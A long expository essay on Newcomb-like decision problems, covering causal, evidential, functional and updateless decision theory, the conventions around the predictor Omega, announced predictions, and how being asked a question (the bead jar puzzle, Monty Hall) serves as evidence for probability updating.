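# Newcomb-like problems in which a predictor questions the agent

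## Predictors, Omega and the decision theories being tested

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and desires. In it, a predictor, which may be a being or a system, forecasts the agent's response and acts on the forecast. Philosophers call a problem Newcomb-like when the outcome depends on a prediction of the agent's choice. In some later variants, the predictor also asks the agent for a probability, a choice or a payment, and the right reply depends on what the predictor has forecast and why it is asking. The original problem is simpler, and the main rival theories of choice developed through the debate over it.

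### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is closed and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A very reliable predictor forecast this choice earlier, and it put the million in box B if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The predictor has since left. The agent knows all of this, including that nothing it does now can change the contents.

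| | Forecast: one box (B is full) | Forecast: two boxes (B is empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick heard it at a cocktail party in 1963 from a mutual friend, Martin David Kruskal of Princeton. Nozick included it in his dissertation and published it in a 1969 essay, *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. He leaned towards taking both boxes but was not satisfied with his own treatment. He reported that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people split nearly evenly over which answer it is. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

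The two principles in Nozick's title are expected utility and dominance, and each yields a short argument. In the expected utility argument, *a* is the predictor's accuracy, assumed to be the same for people who take one box and people who take two. One-boxing has an expected payoff of *a* × $1,000,000. Two-boxing guarantees $1,000 and adds the million only when the predictor is wrong, so its expected payoff is $1,000 + (1 − *a*) × $1,000,000. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever *a* exceeds 0.5005, the accuracy at which both come to $500,500. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) assumes 99% accuracy, which gives $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

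The predictor therefore only has to be right more than 50.05% of the time. The threshold is this low because the prizes are so unequal. In general, it is one half plus the ratio of the small prize to twice the large one, so with $900,000 in box A the predictor would have to be right more than 95% of the time. Using a single figure *a* for accuracy is a simplification. The calculation only requires that the share of one-boxers who find box B full exceed the share of two-boxers who do by more than 0.1 percentage points.

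The dominance argument does not use *a*. Let *p* be the probability that box B is full. Since the choice cannot affect the contents, *p* is the same whether the agent takes one box or both. One-boxing is then worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, illustrates this with a version in which box B has no back, and a friend standing behind it can see inside but cannot signal to the agent. Whatever the friend sees, the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

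One-boxers answer that they end up with more money than two-boxers. Two-boxers reply that the predictor pays people for being irrational, and that a rational person who meets such a predictor is simply unlucky.

### Four decision theories

The two arguments correspond to two general theories. Both theories rank acts by expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's value weighted by its probability. They differ in which probability they use when the agent supposes that it performs an act.

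Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that maximises the ordinary conditional expectation E(*V* | *x*, *act*), where *V* is the value of the outcome, *x* is what the agent has observed and *act* is the option under consideration. An EDT agent treats its own act as evidence about the world, and one-boxing is evidence that box B is full. If the agent is already certain that it will two-box, it cannot condition on one-boxing, because that act has probability zero.

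Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose effects are expected to be best. The probabilities it uses depend on the act, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* specifies that this dependence must be causal and not merely evidential. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a CDT agent maximises E(*V* | do(*act*), *x*). The "do" means that the agent imagines intervening to set the act, recomputes the act's effects, and holds everything else fixed. The act does not affect what is in Box B, so the probability that the box is full does not change with the act, and the agent takes both boxes.

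Nozick challenged one-boxers to explain how his problem differs from certain medical cases with the same payoffs. Yudkowsky and Soares use one about smoking. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also causes a fatal cancer in 99% of those who have it, compared with 1% of everyone else. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. A CDT agent smokes. On the standard reading, an EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, and most people find that absurd. Some defenders of EDT argue that the agent's craving already provides this evidence, so smoking adds none, but the same argument leads to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

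A principled decision theory might recommend both one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion problem if the two cases differ. Yudkowsky's evidence that they do comes from causal decision theory (CDT) itself. Before the predictor examines it, a CDT agent will accept a binding commitment to one-box, because the commitment causes the predictor to fill the box. It will refuse a binding commitment never to smoke, because that commitment would not remove the lesion.

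Functional decision theory (FDT) builds on that difference. An FDT agent chooses as if fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of it to two calculators that are both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither causes the other to display 7336, but anyone who understands calculators would expect them to show the same sum. The agent maximises E(*V* | do(FDT(*x*) = *act*)), which intervenes on the procedure's output rather than on the agent's physical movement. An FDT agent one-boxes because the prediction depends on that output, and it smokes because the presence of the lesion doesn't depend on it.

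A drawback is that the agent must reason about what would follow if a mathematical calculation had a different result from its actual one. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general method for this. Their formula requires a diagram of what depends on the procedure's output, and they describe working out how to draw this diagram from observation as perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

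Updateless decision theory (UDT) is based on a different objection, which concerns when the agent weighs its options. Wei Dai (2009) set out the first version in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, posted on the forum LessWrong. The forum's reference page, *Updateless Decision Theory*, illustrates the theory's terms with a small example. Someone tosses a fair coin, shows the agent the result and offers a choice of $10 or $20. The same person also simulates what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ.

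Before the toss, the agent assigns heads and tails a probability of one half each. These probabilities are its prior, meaning those it holds before taking a piece of evidence into account. If it saw heads, it would ordinarily update by assigning heads a probability of 1. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation it might face. There are four policies here: always choose $10, always choose $20, choose $10 on heads and $20 on tails, or choose $20 on heads and $10 on tails. Under the prior, their expected values are $10, $20, $0 and $0, respectively.

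A UDT agent follows the policy that is best by the prior, even after learning which situation is actual. It therefore chooses "always $20" and takes $20 when it sees heads. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of each policy *f* as a sum over every way the world might go, with the utility of each multiplied by the probability the agent gives it on the supposition that it implements *f*. The agent does this calculation once, before any input arrives, and afterwards looks up its answer in the chosen policy.

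Ranking whole policies fixed a flaw in Dai's first version, which picked the best reply to each observation separately. That method can fail in the coin example. Suppose the agent treats its answer on the other face as independent of its answer on this one, and thinks the other answer is more than two-thirds likely to be $10. Then $10 looks like the better answer on this face too, and the agent may lose half the money.

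Seeing the coin doesn't hurt the agent in that example, because an agent that has updated on heads still wants the two answers to match. It does hurt the agent in problems such as counterfactual mugging. In that problem, a predictor asks for $100 after a coin lands tails, and would have paid $10,000 on heads to an agent that would pay on tails.

UDT and FDT are closely related, and both recommend one-boxing. They differ mainly in how the agent supposes that its procedure gives a particular output. FDT intervenes on a diagram, as CDT does, but at a different point. Dai preferred an approach closer to EDT, in which the agent treats the procedure's output as a mathematical fact it is uncertain about and conditions on it. That requires a theory of probability for mathematical facts, which nobody has properly worked out, as LessWrong acknowledges. A smaller difference is that the repaired form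 of UDT ranks policies by definition, while the published formula for FDT ranks single acts, although Yudkowsky and Soares note that they favour a version that ranks policies.

### Omega

Nozick's predictor was an unnamed being. In later writing, especially on LessWrong, it is usually called Omega. LessWrong lists the stipulations that come with the name. Omega has made no known error in hundreds of experiments. It has always described the set-up truthfully and has never left out anything important. It meets each person only once. It uses only ordinary computation, not time travel or mind control.

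Each of these assumptions rules out a way around the problem. Because Omega is honest, the agent can take the description of the problem at face value and need not suspect a trick. Because they meet only once, the agent has no reputation to build. Without the ban on time travel, the agent's choice might cause the contents of the box, and a CDT agent would then one-box too.

By convention, Omega is honest, is always or almost always right, and behaves as the problem statement specifies. Its motives are inscrutable and do not enter the calculation. For the agent, Omega is more like a machine with a known rule than an opponent to outguess. Whether an agent could ever be justified in believing so much about a stranger is disputed.

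Newcomb's problem needs a further rule for agents that decide by tossing a coin. In the original statement, the predictor leaves box B empty if it expects the agent to do this. The preferred assumption on the Alignment Forum page about the problem is that Omega can also predict the coin, so that the payoff depends only on what the agent chooses and not on how it chooses. If the predictor is perfectly accurate, the agent cannot take both boxes and find the million, so it is unclear what an agent is doing when it weighs that possibility.

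### Asking aloud and consulting a model

A predictor can question an agent directly, or it can question a model or copy of the agent, perhaps without the agent ever knowing. Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a short computer program that includes both kinds of query. When Omega asks for the money, the program runs the agent's own decision procedure. To work out what the agent would have answered had the coin landed the other way, the program runs a separate function, Omega_Predict, which takes the agent's procedure as input. The agent has to examine that function and judge how accurately it predicts the procedure's answer.

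The distinction can reverse the answer to Newcomb's problem. One contributor to a LessWrong discussion, *Is Omega Impossible?*, imagines a predictor that asks people what they will do and believes them. It may well beat chance, because some people are honest. The predictor fills the box according to the reply, so an agent who has said "one box" knows that the million is there, and its later choice gives no further evidence about it. Suppose that 80% of people keep their word. All four theories would still recommend that an agent willing to lie say "one box" and take both, even though the predictor's accuracy is far above 50.05% and the earlier formula therefore seems to favor taking one box.

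The trick fails against an accurate model because the model's answer and the agent's answer come from the same procedure. The agent cannot arrange for the model to take one box while it takes two itself, unless it can tell which of them it is. A CDT agent regards the model's answer as already fixed, while an FDT or UDT agent regards it as another result of the decision it is making now.

An analyst can start with the predictor's protocol, the rule it uses to decide whom to approach, what to ask and how to respond. The next step is to update on having been approached and asked, and to set a prior over the predictor's goals and how well it knows the agent. The analyst can then compute what each theory recommends, check whether the answer changes when the prior includes rival predictors, and consider whether the one answering might be a copy. Judging what the result shows about the theories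 is worthwhile only after these steps.

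## Writing down what the predictor does

Most descriptions of Newcomb's problem specify the money precisely but say little about how the predictor works. Nozick's 1969 essay gave the predictor a track record, made the agent almost certain that the forecast is right, and added that one might tell a longer story. In one popular version, the predictor is God, or a graduate student from another planet who has measured people's brains. *against newcomb* (2025) stresses how many different readings the problem allows. Some of the differences between these readings change what the agent should do.

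### Five things to settle

A usable problem description specifies what the predictor knows and when it learns it, how it forms its forecast, and what it does for every possible response. It also specifies how the predictor chooses whom to approach and what to ask, and how much of all of this the agent knows.

A CDT agent would commit to one-boxing before the predictor examines it but would take both boxes afterwards, so CDT has no definite recommendation if the problem leaves out when the predictor makes its forecast. The philosopher Simon Burgess advised agents to commit to one-boxing while they can still influence the brain state that the predictor will read. Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, objected that agents could not use this advice to commit first and take both boxes later, because a reliable predictor would foresee that plan too.

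A predictor's method matters as much as its accuracy, as in the earlier case of the predictor that asks people and believes their answers. An agent can likewise take both boxes if the predictor relies on essays the agent once published in favour of one-boxing, because the agent already knows what the essays imply.

The predictor's rule must also cover every response, including responses to things the agent might see. Yudkowsky describes a version by Gary Drescher in which box B is transparent. Omega puts the million in only if it predicts that the agent will take B alone whether B looks full or empty, and it errs 1% of the time. The simpler rule "fill B if the agent will take B alone" doesn't work here because the agent's choice can depend on what it sees in B. The table gives the payoff for each policy under three rules, ignoring errors.

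| Agent's policy | Fill B if the agent will take B alone | Fill B if the agent would take B alone on seeing it full | Drescher's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| B alone, always | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| B alone if full, both if empty | $1,000,000 or $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Both if full, B alone if empty | No forecast is correct | $0 | $0 |
| Both, always | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

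Under the plain rule, an agent that takes both boxes when B is full and only B when it is empty proves any forecast wrong. An agent that takes only B when it is full and both boxes when it is empty makes either forecast come true, so the rule doesn't determine which forecast the predictor will make.

The value of a predictor's track record as evidence depends on whom the predictor chose to approach. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* supposes that Omega has run 67 experiments without an error, and remarks that this is realistic because people often hold strong opinions about the problem. If Omega had approached only people with strong opinions, its record would be much weaker evidence for an undecided agent. The agent also wouldn't know what being approached was evidence of.

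Finally, whether an agent faces a Newcomb-like problem depends on what it believes. Maitzen and Wilson (2003), in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, point out that an agent who doesn't know that the contents of box B depend on a forecast has no reason to leave $1,000 behind. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a post on the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's blog, concedes that suitable predictors are hard to find but holds that anyone who believes, even falsely, that their choice has been predicted faces the problem. If an agent instead suspects a conjuring trick, with a hidden slot for slipping the money in or out, it thinks its choice causes the contents, and CDT recommends one-boxing.

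### Agents that toss a coin

Descriptions of the predictor have the most gaps when the agent randomises. Under the original rule, which leaves B empty for anyone who decides at random, an agent that tosses a fair coin gets $500 on average. The short forum post *How to formalize predictors* compares three accounts of what a predictor could learn about such an agent.

Let *q* be the probability that the agent takes only B. The predictor may learn *q*. It may sample the agent's decision procedure, so that its forecast is an independent result with the same odds. Or it may foresee the act, so that its forecast always matches what the coin makes the agent do.

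A predictor that takes a sample fills B with probability *q*, and the agent adds the $1,000 from box A with probability 1 − *q*. The average payoff is therefore $1,000 + $999,000*q*, which is highest when *q* is 1. The average is the same if the predictor foresees the act, so an agent who flips a fair coin averages $500,500 against either predictor. Only the spread of payoffs differs, because the agent ends up with $1,000,000 or $1,000 if the predictor foresees the act, but may also end up with $1,001,000 or nothing if it samples.

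Suppose the predictor knows the agent's odds and fills B unless the agent is certain to take both boxes. If the agent takes B alone with any probability *q* above zero, B is full and the average payoff is $1,001,000 − $1,000*q*. An agent that takes B alone 1% of the time averages $1,000,990, and one that does so 0.1% of the time averages $1,000,999. Lowering *q* raises the average until *q* reaches zero, when the payoff drops to $1,000. The agent has no best strategy, because for every strategy that wins the million there is a slightly better one.

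For this reason, the post rejects the account on which the predictor learns the odds. It also rejects the account on which the predictor foresees the act, because the predictor would then have to foresee every source of randomness the agent might use. A commenter replied that a decision theory only has to rank the available options correctly and can accept that some problems have no best option. That seems right about decision theories, but an analyst who wants to compare their recommendations still has good reason to avoid a rule under which none of them can recommend anything.

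Repeated sampling gives the predictor much of the same knowledge without infinite precision, and restores a best strategy. Suppose the predictor takes ten samples and leaves B empty only if all ten show two-boxing. The average payoff is $1,000,000 × (1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁰) + $1,000 × (1 − *q*). It peaks at about $1,000,323, when the agent takes both boxes roughly 36% of the time.

Sampling also lets the analyst remove the predictor from the problem. The agent faces the same choice twice and cannot tell the two occasions apart. One answer determines whether B is full, and the other determines which boxes the agent takes. This is an ordinary game with one forgetful player. The author finds that the player should one-box in Newcomb's problem and pay in counterfactual mugging. For transparent boxes, he has the predictor sample what the agent does on seeing both boxes filled, which is the rule in the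 table's middle column of payoffs.

Which account applies depends on the predictor's powers. One commenter distinguished a mind reader, which knows only the odds before the coin lands, from a being that can calculate the movements of the hand and the air. The second foresees the act unless the coin depends on quantum randomness, in which case it can only sample. A being that has already watched the whole history of the universe foresees the act in every case. Another commenter suggested specifying the kind of predictor and checking whether the answer would change for the other kinds.

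A predictor can respond even to beliefs that play no part in a choice. In *The Unexpected Clanging*, Omega's action depends on what the agent expects, although the agent makes no decision based on that expectation. The puzzle is designed so that the agent cannot win.

### Predictions the agent hears

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor does not tell the agent its forecast. In a puzzle from an online forum, a predictor called Omega appears and tells the agent it has predicted that the agent will give it $5. Omega is honest and never wrong. The question is whether the agent pays.

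The puzzle's author answered yes. If the agent were going to refuse, Omega would have foreseen it and not made the announcement. The agent's reason for paying could be anything, such as a long argument or an offer of $10 in return.

An announcement can affect what the agent does, so an honest and accurate Omega can announce only a forecast that stays true once the agent has heard it. Such a forecast is called a fixed point, because the announced act is the same as the act the announcement leads to. If the agent always pays or always refuses, regardless of the announcement, Omega can announce only that act. If the agent does whatever it hears, Omega may announce either act. If the agent does the opposite of whatever it hears, neither forecast would be true, so Omega cannot make an announcement.

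So an agent that would refuse to pay never hears that it will pay. Omega doesn't need the power to make anyone pay, because the condition restricts what Omega can say, not what the agent can do. One contributor to the discussion said he would not tell strangers they were about to give him $5, because they wouldn't, though he might if people usually did.

Another contributor thought the puzzle rested on a mismatch of language. Asking "What do you do?" suggests that the choice is open and that the listener knows everything relevant, but the announcement implies that the matter is settled. Readers picture a stranger making an odd claim on an ordinary day, and themselves walking away. He later withdrew most of this argument, but it explains why people resist the puzzle's answer. The scene they imagine contains no reason to pay, so Omega would not make the announcement there.

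Expecting to pay is also different from having a reason to pay. An agent that learns that Omega will soon make the announcement should expect a strong reason to pay to appear. According to one reply, if no such reason appears, the agent has no grounds for acting as if one had. An agent that follows this advice hears the announcement only if such a reason is going to appear.

An agent may also pay out of fear. Suppose Omega says that the agent will pay within one minute. An agent determined to refuse should grow more worried as the seconds pass, since something will have to change its behaviour and there is less time left for that to happen gently. One contributor said he would pay at once rather than wait for a seizure or a lightning strike. The reply was that his readiness to pay out of fear is what would allow Omega to make the announcement to him.

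The answer is less certain if Omega can make mistakes. Suppose that one announcement in a million is wrong. Nearly all of the wrong announcements will be about people who planned to refuse, while almost none of the correct ones will be. If only about one in a million of the people who paid had planned to refuse, an agent that plans to refuse has roughly even odds of keeping its $5.

An honest announcement can also be about the result of an act. In *Inadmissible games and counterfactuals*, Schwarz imagines a time traveller who offers the agent a toss of a fair coin, in which the agent wins $2 on heads and loses $1 on tails. The time traveller has seen the day's results and truthfully says that all fair coins tossed today will land tails.

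An agent that tosses the coin can be confident of losing $1, so it would have done better to decline. But if it declines, that looks like a mistake too, because the time traveller has reported only what actually happens and knows nothing about tosses that never take place. Had the agent tossed the coin, heads would have been as likely as tails, and the toss would have been worth 50 cents on average.

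Some versions of CDT, including those of Allan Gibbard and William Harper and of James Joyce, evaluate an act using the probability that an outcome would come about if the agent performed it. Let *t* be the agent's probability that it will toss the coin. On these versions, tossing is worth −$1 × *t* + $0.50 × (1 − *t*), which is positive when *t* is below one third and negative when it is above. Each option therefore looks better as the agent becomes more confident that it will choose the other. EDT and David Lewis's version of CDT both recommend declining, whatever the agent expects to do. Schwarz concludes that anyone who finds declining clearly right should prefer Lewis's version to the others, and that anyone who finds neither option rational has a new argument against both Lewis's version and EDT.

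A commenter doubted that the time traveller could tell the agent about actual tosses without also telling it about merely possible ones, because the truth about what would have happened depends on similarity to what does happen. Whoever writes the problem can settle this by stating whether the announcement covers only tosses that take place or also those that would have taken place.

### Whether to stipulate so much

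Writing out all these details produces a predictor unlike anything anyone has met. Defenders say Omega is meant to be this way, to remove uncertainty about rules and motives. They compare it to the simplifications of physics, or to the small tests that programmers run on one part of a program at a time. On this view, a person who promises to trick Omega has avoided the question, like someone who answers the trolley problem by saying he has a grenade to destroy the track.

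Critics answer that ruling out every alternative response makes a problem less informative. One of them gave the example of waiting for a date who is late. A real person waits a while and then sends a message. A theorist rules out the message, then every other sensible response, and is left with a situation that any normal person would run away from. Models of gravity still work if a planet moves by a millimetre, but many decision problems stop working when one detail changes. The critic proposed that inventors of such problems first try them as parlour games between ordinary people, for stakes of about ten dollars, and learn from any failures.

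Newcomb's problem does fairly well on that test. With $10 in box B and $1 in box A, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, which a close friend might manage. Small changes in accuracy change the expected payoffs only slightly. The announced prediction is much more sensitive to accuracy. A perfect Omega makes payment certain, while an error rate of one in a million may leave someone determined to refuse with even odds. The critics are therefore right about some of these problems, and an analyst can identify them by relaxing one stipulation at a time.

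Mackie's *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation* (1977) makes the more radical objection that any conceivable explanation of the predictor's reliability makes the problem incoherent, and concludes that it "simply cannot occur". Agents that are computer programs are a strong counterexample, because a predictor can run the program in advance, fill the box according to the output and leave. The predictor's reliability then needs no trickery or backward causation.

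### Does the description ever end?

Maitzen and Wilson claim that more detail cannot help, because nobody can describe the problem in finitely many words. The agent believes that the predictor has forecast how many boxes it will take, and they ask in which circumstances it will take them. These cannot be circumstances in which the agent has never heard of a forecast, because taking both boxes would then be trivially correct. The agent must therefore believe, in those circumstances, that the predictor has forecast "how many boxes it will take", and the phrase that needed explaining appears again. The regress stops only if the phrase means "two boxes", but then the agent knows that B is empty, and the answer is again trivial.

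The argument seems to fail, because a predictor can identify an event without describing the beliefs of the person involved. For example, "How many boxes will this person carry out of this room at noon?" is a finite question. The person's beliefs about the forecast will influence the answer, but the question does not have to list them. Similarly, a predictor program can take the agent's program as its input. A program can even print its own complete text, so self-reference does not require an infinite description.

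Maitzen and Wilson raise another regress against dropping the predictor and keeping only the probabilities. The probability that B is full, given that the agent takes B alone, is defined only if the agent might take B alone. They say that a rational agent gives that act some chance only if it already accepts the probability, and that it can accept the probability only if it gives the act some chance. But an agent that is still deliberating can give both acts some chance before it knows which is rational, and this is enough to define the probabilities.

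They also apply their reasoning to the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They conclude that nobody understands this game either. But a table of four outcomes defines the game completely, which suggests that their argument proves too much.

Their question about circumstances does matter when B is transparent, because the plain rule fails unless it specifies whether the forecast is about an agent that sees a full box or an empty one. Even then, the answer they call trivial is open to dispute. Under Drescher's rule, with a 1% error in either direction, always taking B alone earns an average of $990,000, while taking both boxes whenever B looks empty and B alone otherwise earns an average of $10,990. UDT therefore recommends taking B alone even when the agent can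 see that B is empty.

### Slezak's demon

Slezak agrees that the problem has no right answer, but he thinks its circularity is intelligible. He calls the predictor a demon and objects to attempts to give it a plausible mechanism. Many philosophers suppose that an earlier brain state causes both the forecast and the choice, as a gene might cause both smoking and cancer. Slezak thinks this replaces the puzzle with an easier one. In his view, the mysterious link between the choice and the contents of the box defines the problem, and an agent facing the demon is playing against its own reflection.

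He compares the problem to the Liar paradox, the sentence "This sentence is false." Suppose the agent chooses the opposite of whatever the demon predicts, and the demon predicts whatever the agent chooses. The agent then chooses the opposite of what it chooses, which is a contradiction.

That contradiction is real, but it arises in a different problem. An ordinary two-boxer doesn't try to do the opposite of the forecast, and couldn't do so reliably because the forecast is hidden. Slezak's formula fits an agent that learns the forecast, by hearing it or by seeing inside a transparent box, and then does the opposite. In those cases, the consistency condition already shows that an accurate predictor cannot announce a forecast or follow the plain rule. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, also defends the legitimacy of Newcomb's problem against Slezak and against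 Maitzen and Wilson.

Slezak calls the demon an inessential step in what is really an attempt to anticipate one's own decision, and he proposes replacing it with laboratory equipment. Electrodes on the scalp can detect brain activity about 400 milliseconds before a person is aware of deciding. A computer could use that signal to fill or empty the box before the person consciously chooses. In *Realizing Newcomb's Problem* (2013), he again proposes an experiment that he considers easy to carry out.

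Such an experiment would give the predictor the kind of ordinary mechanism he says the puzzle excludes. CDT's recommendation would also depend on when the decision happens. If the early brain activity is already the decision, then the decision causes the contents of the box, and CDT recommends one-boxing. If the decision comes 400 milliseconds later, the computer has already set the contents, and CDT recommends taking both boxes.

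## What being asked a question tells the agent

A predictor's protocol covers what it asks as well as how it treats the reply, so the question itself can be evidence. The clearest example is a puzzle with no boxes and no forecast, from the LessWrong post *Bead Jar Guesses* (Alicorn, 2009). Omega holds an opaque jar. Omega says that the jar contains some solid-coloured beads and that it is about to draw one. It asks the agent for the probability that the bead will be red.

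### Three answers to the bead jar

Alicorn's answer was 0.083, or 1/12, because red is one of twelve basic colour words in English and the agent has no reason to favour any of them. The figure depends on how English divides up colours. Navy and cyan are both kinds of blue in English but separate colours in Russian, so a Russian speaker would count differently. One commenter started from wavelengths instead. Red covers 620 to 750 nanometres of a visible spectrum that runs from 380 to 750, which would make the probability about 0.35.

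Other commenters defended 1/2. One argued that an agent with no information has no reason to favour either "the bead is red" or its denial. On this view, people who give a lottery ticket a 50% chance because it either wins or doesn't are wrong only because they ignore what they know about lotteries. But the agent knows that red is one of several colours, and the commenter accepted that such knowledge is information. The argument therefore supports 1/2 only for an agent that doesn't know what "red" means. A better case for 1/2 came from someone who suggested that Omega may have copied the puzzles people set each other, which often use jars with two colours.

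A third group said they had no probability to give, because a probability summarises information and they had none to summarise. One of them would tell Omega only that the number lies between 0 and 1. This view has a long history in statistics, and R. A. Fisher and Andrei Kolmogorov both held that some events have no probability. But it doesn't help an agent that has to bet, because the bets the agent accepts will commit it to a narrower range.

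Even an agent that accepts 1/12 should be ready to revise it. A commenter compared the jar with a fair twelve-sided die, which also has a 1/12 chance of landing on one. Suppose someone offers even odds that the frequency over a million trials will be within 1% of the agent's estimate. A sensible agent would take that bet on the die but not on the jar. It is sure how the die works, but its 1/12 for the jar is an average over many possible jars. Evidence about which jar it faces can change that average a lot, and Omega's question may provide such evidence.

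In reply to a question in the comments, Alicorn said that Omega's choice of question has no correlation with the actual colour, apart from showing that red is a colour. Another commenter pointed out that this assumption was important and that the original puzzle had left it out.

### Updating on the question

The agent should update on the event that Omega asked this question, which is more specific than the fact that red beads are possible. Each hypothesis should cover both the jar and the asker. The agent multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability that Omega would have asked this question if the hypothesis were true, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If *H* is a hypothesis and *Q* is the event that Omega asked the question, then

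P(*H* | *Q*) = P(*H*) × P(*Q* | *H*) / P(*Q*).

Suppose the agent knows that the jar holds two of the twelve colours in equal parts, and that every pair of colours is equally likely. Red is in the jar with probability 1/6, and half the beads are red if it is, so the probability of drawing red starts at 1/12. The table shows what happens to this probability when three different askers mention red.

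| Which colours Omega asks about | Chance of asking about red if it is in the jar | Chance of asking about red if it is not | Probability of a red bead after the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the twelve, at random | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Only colours in the jar | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Only colours not in the jar | 0 | 1/10 | 0 |

If the agent thinks the three askers equally likely, its credence in each stays at one third after the question. Averaged over all the possible jars, each asker had a 1/12 chance of mentioning red, so the question is no evidence for one asker over another. The probability of a red bead is therefore the average of 1/12, 1/2 and 0, which is 7/36. The question has more than doubled the probability, although Omega has made no claim about red.

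Small differences in wording can change which asker the agent faces. In one reply, Alicorn suggested assuming that Omega had picked red at random "out of whatever colors the beads come in". The answer is 1/12 if this means the colours that beads can have, but 1/2 if it means the colours of the beads in this jar.

Some commenters thought that the agent should ignore the question because Omega's reasons are unknowable and it can easily ask about beads that aren't there. Alicorn wrote that a question from Omega doesn't mean what the same question from a human would mean. Another commenter said that a psychologist running a study probably would ask about a colour that was likely to come up, and raised the probability of red for that case. Both positions are claims about how the questioner chooses what to ask. The question carries no information only if Omega was equally likely to ask it whether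 or not red was in the jar, and an agent needs some reason to believe that too.

### Monty Hall

Probability theorists have already settled a similar problem, the Monty Hall problem. A car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. The agent picks door 1. The host opens door 3, which has a goat behind it, and offers the agent the chance to switch to door 2. Under the usual assumptions, switching wins two times in three, though most people think it makes no difference.

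Those assumptions are about the host. Fallis and Lewis, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, point out that the best-known statement of the puzzle, in Marilyn vos Savant's 1990 magazine column, doesn't specify that the host had to reveal a goat or offer a switch, or how he chooses when both other doors have goats. The next table covers four possible hosts. Its middle columns show how likely the agent was to see door 3 opened to reveal a goat and be offered a switch, depending on where the car is.

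| Host's rule | If the car is behind door 1 | If the car is behind door 2 | Switching wins with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reveals a goat, choosing at random when he can | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Opens door 2 or 3 at random and happens to reveal a goat | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Offers a switch only if the first pick was right | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Always reveals a goat, opening the lowest-numbered door he can | 0 | 1 | 1 |

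The stories of the second and fourth hosts come from Rosenthal's *Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl* (2005). One slips on a banana peel and knocks a door open. The other is so tired that he crawls to the nearest door he may open. Rosenthal solves all such cases with what he calls the Proportionality Principle: if several alternatives start out equally likely, their updated probabilities are proportional to how likely each made the observed event. This is the special case of the bead jar rule with equal priors.

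The host's rule can also change what the agent learns when he opens a particular door, without changing how well the agent does overall. Against the crawling host, switching wins every time he opens door 3 but only half the time he opens door 2. He opens door 2 twice as often as door 3, so an agent that always switches still wins two thirds of its games.

### When the agent does not know the protocol

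The statistician Glenn Shafer argued in 1985 that learning *B* justifies updating on *B* only if a protocol had specified *B* as something the agent might learn. In *On the History and Limitations of Probability Updating* (2021), he illustrated this with a tree for an agent who makes three yes-or-no observations in a fixed order. There are eight possible sequences of results and 256 sets of sequences, but the tree has only seven branching points. The agent can never update on most of the 256 sets, because no course of events would give it exactly that information.

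Many Bayesians hold that an agent should update on everything it has learned, including the fact that it has learned these things. Shafer answers that this view already requires a protocol, since the agent needs a probability for every way information might have reached it. He thinks leaving this requirement unstated invites paradox and is deceptive, because stating it makes it obvious that people often can't meet it.

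In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern distinguish a "naive" space of possibilities, which covers only the facts of interest, from a "sophisticated" one, which also covers what the agent might observe in each case. For Monty Hall, the naive space has three possibilities, one for each place the car could be, and the sophisticated space also includes which door the host would open. An agent can safely update in the naive space only if the message was equally likely in every possibility it leaves open. Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random, because the agent gets only a coarse description of the truth. The condition holds for the host who slips and for the bead-jar asker who picks any colour at random, but not for the standard host.

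An agent that doesn't know the protocol may still be able to work out how much it matters. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) discusses a die roll that someone reports only as "1 to 4" or "3 to 6". If the roll was 3 or 4, both reports are true and the speaker must choose. Suppose the die is fair and the agent hears "1 to 4". Simply ruling out 5 and 6 gives a probability of 1/2 that the roll was 3 or 4, but if the speaker chooses between true reports by tossing a coin, the correct probability is 1/3. Across all the ways the speaker might choose, it ranges from 0 to 1/2, so simply ruling out 5 and 6 gives the highest possible value.

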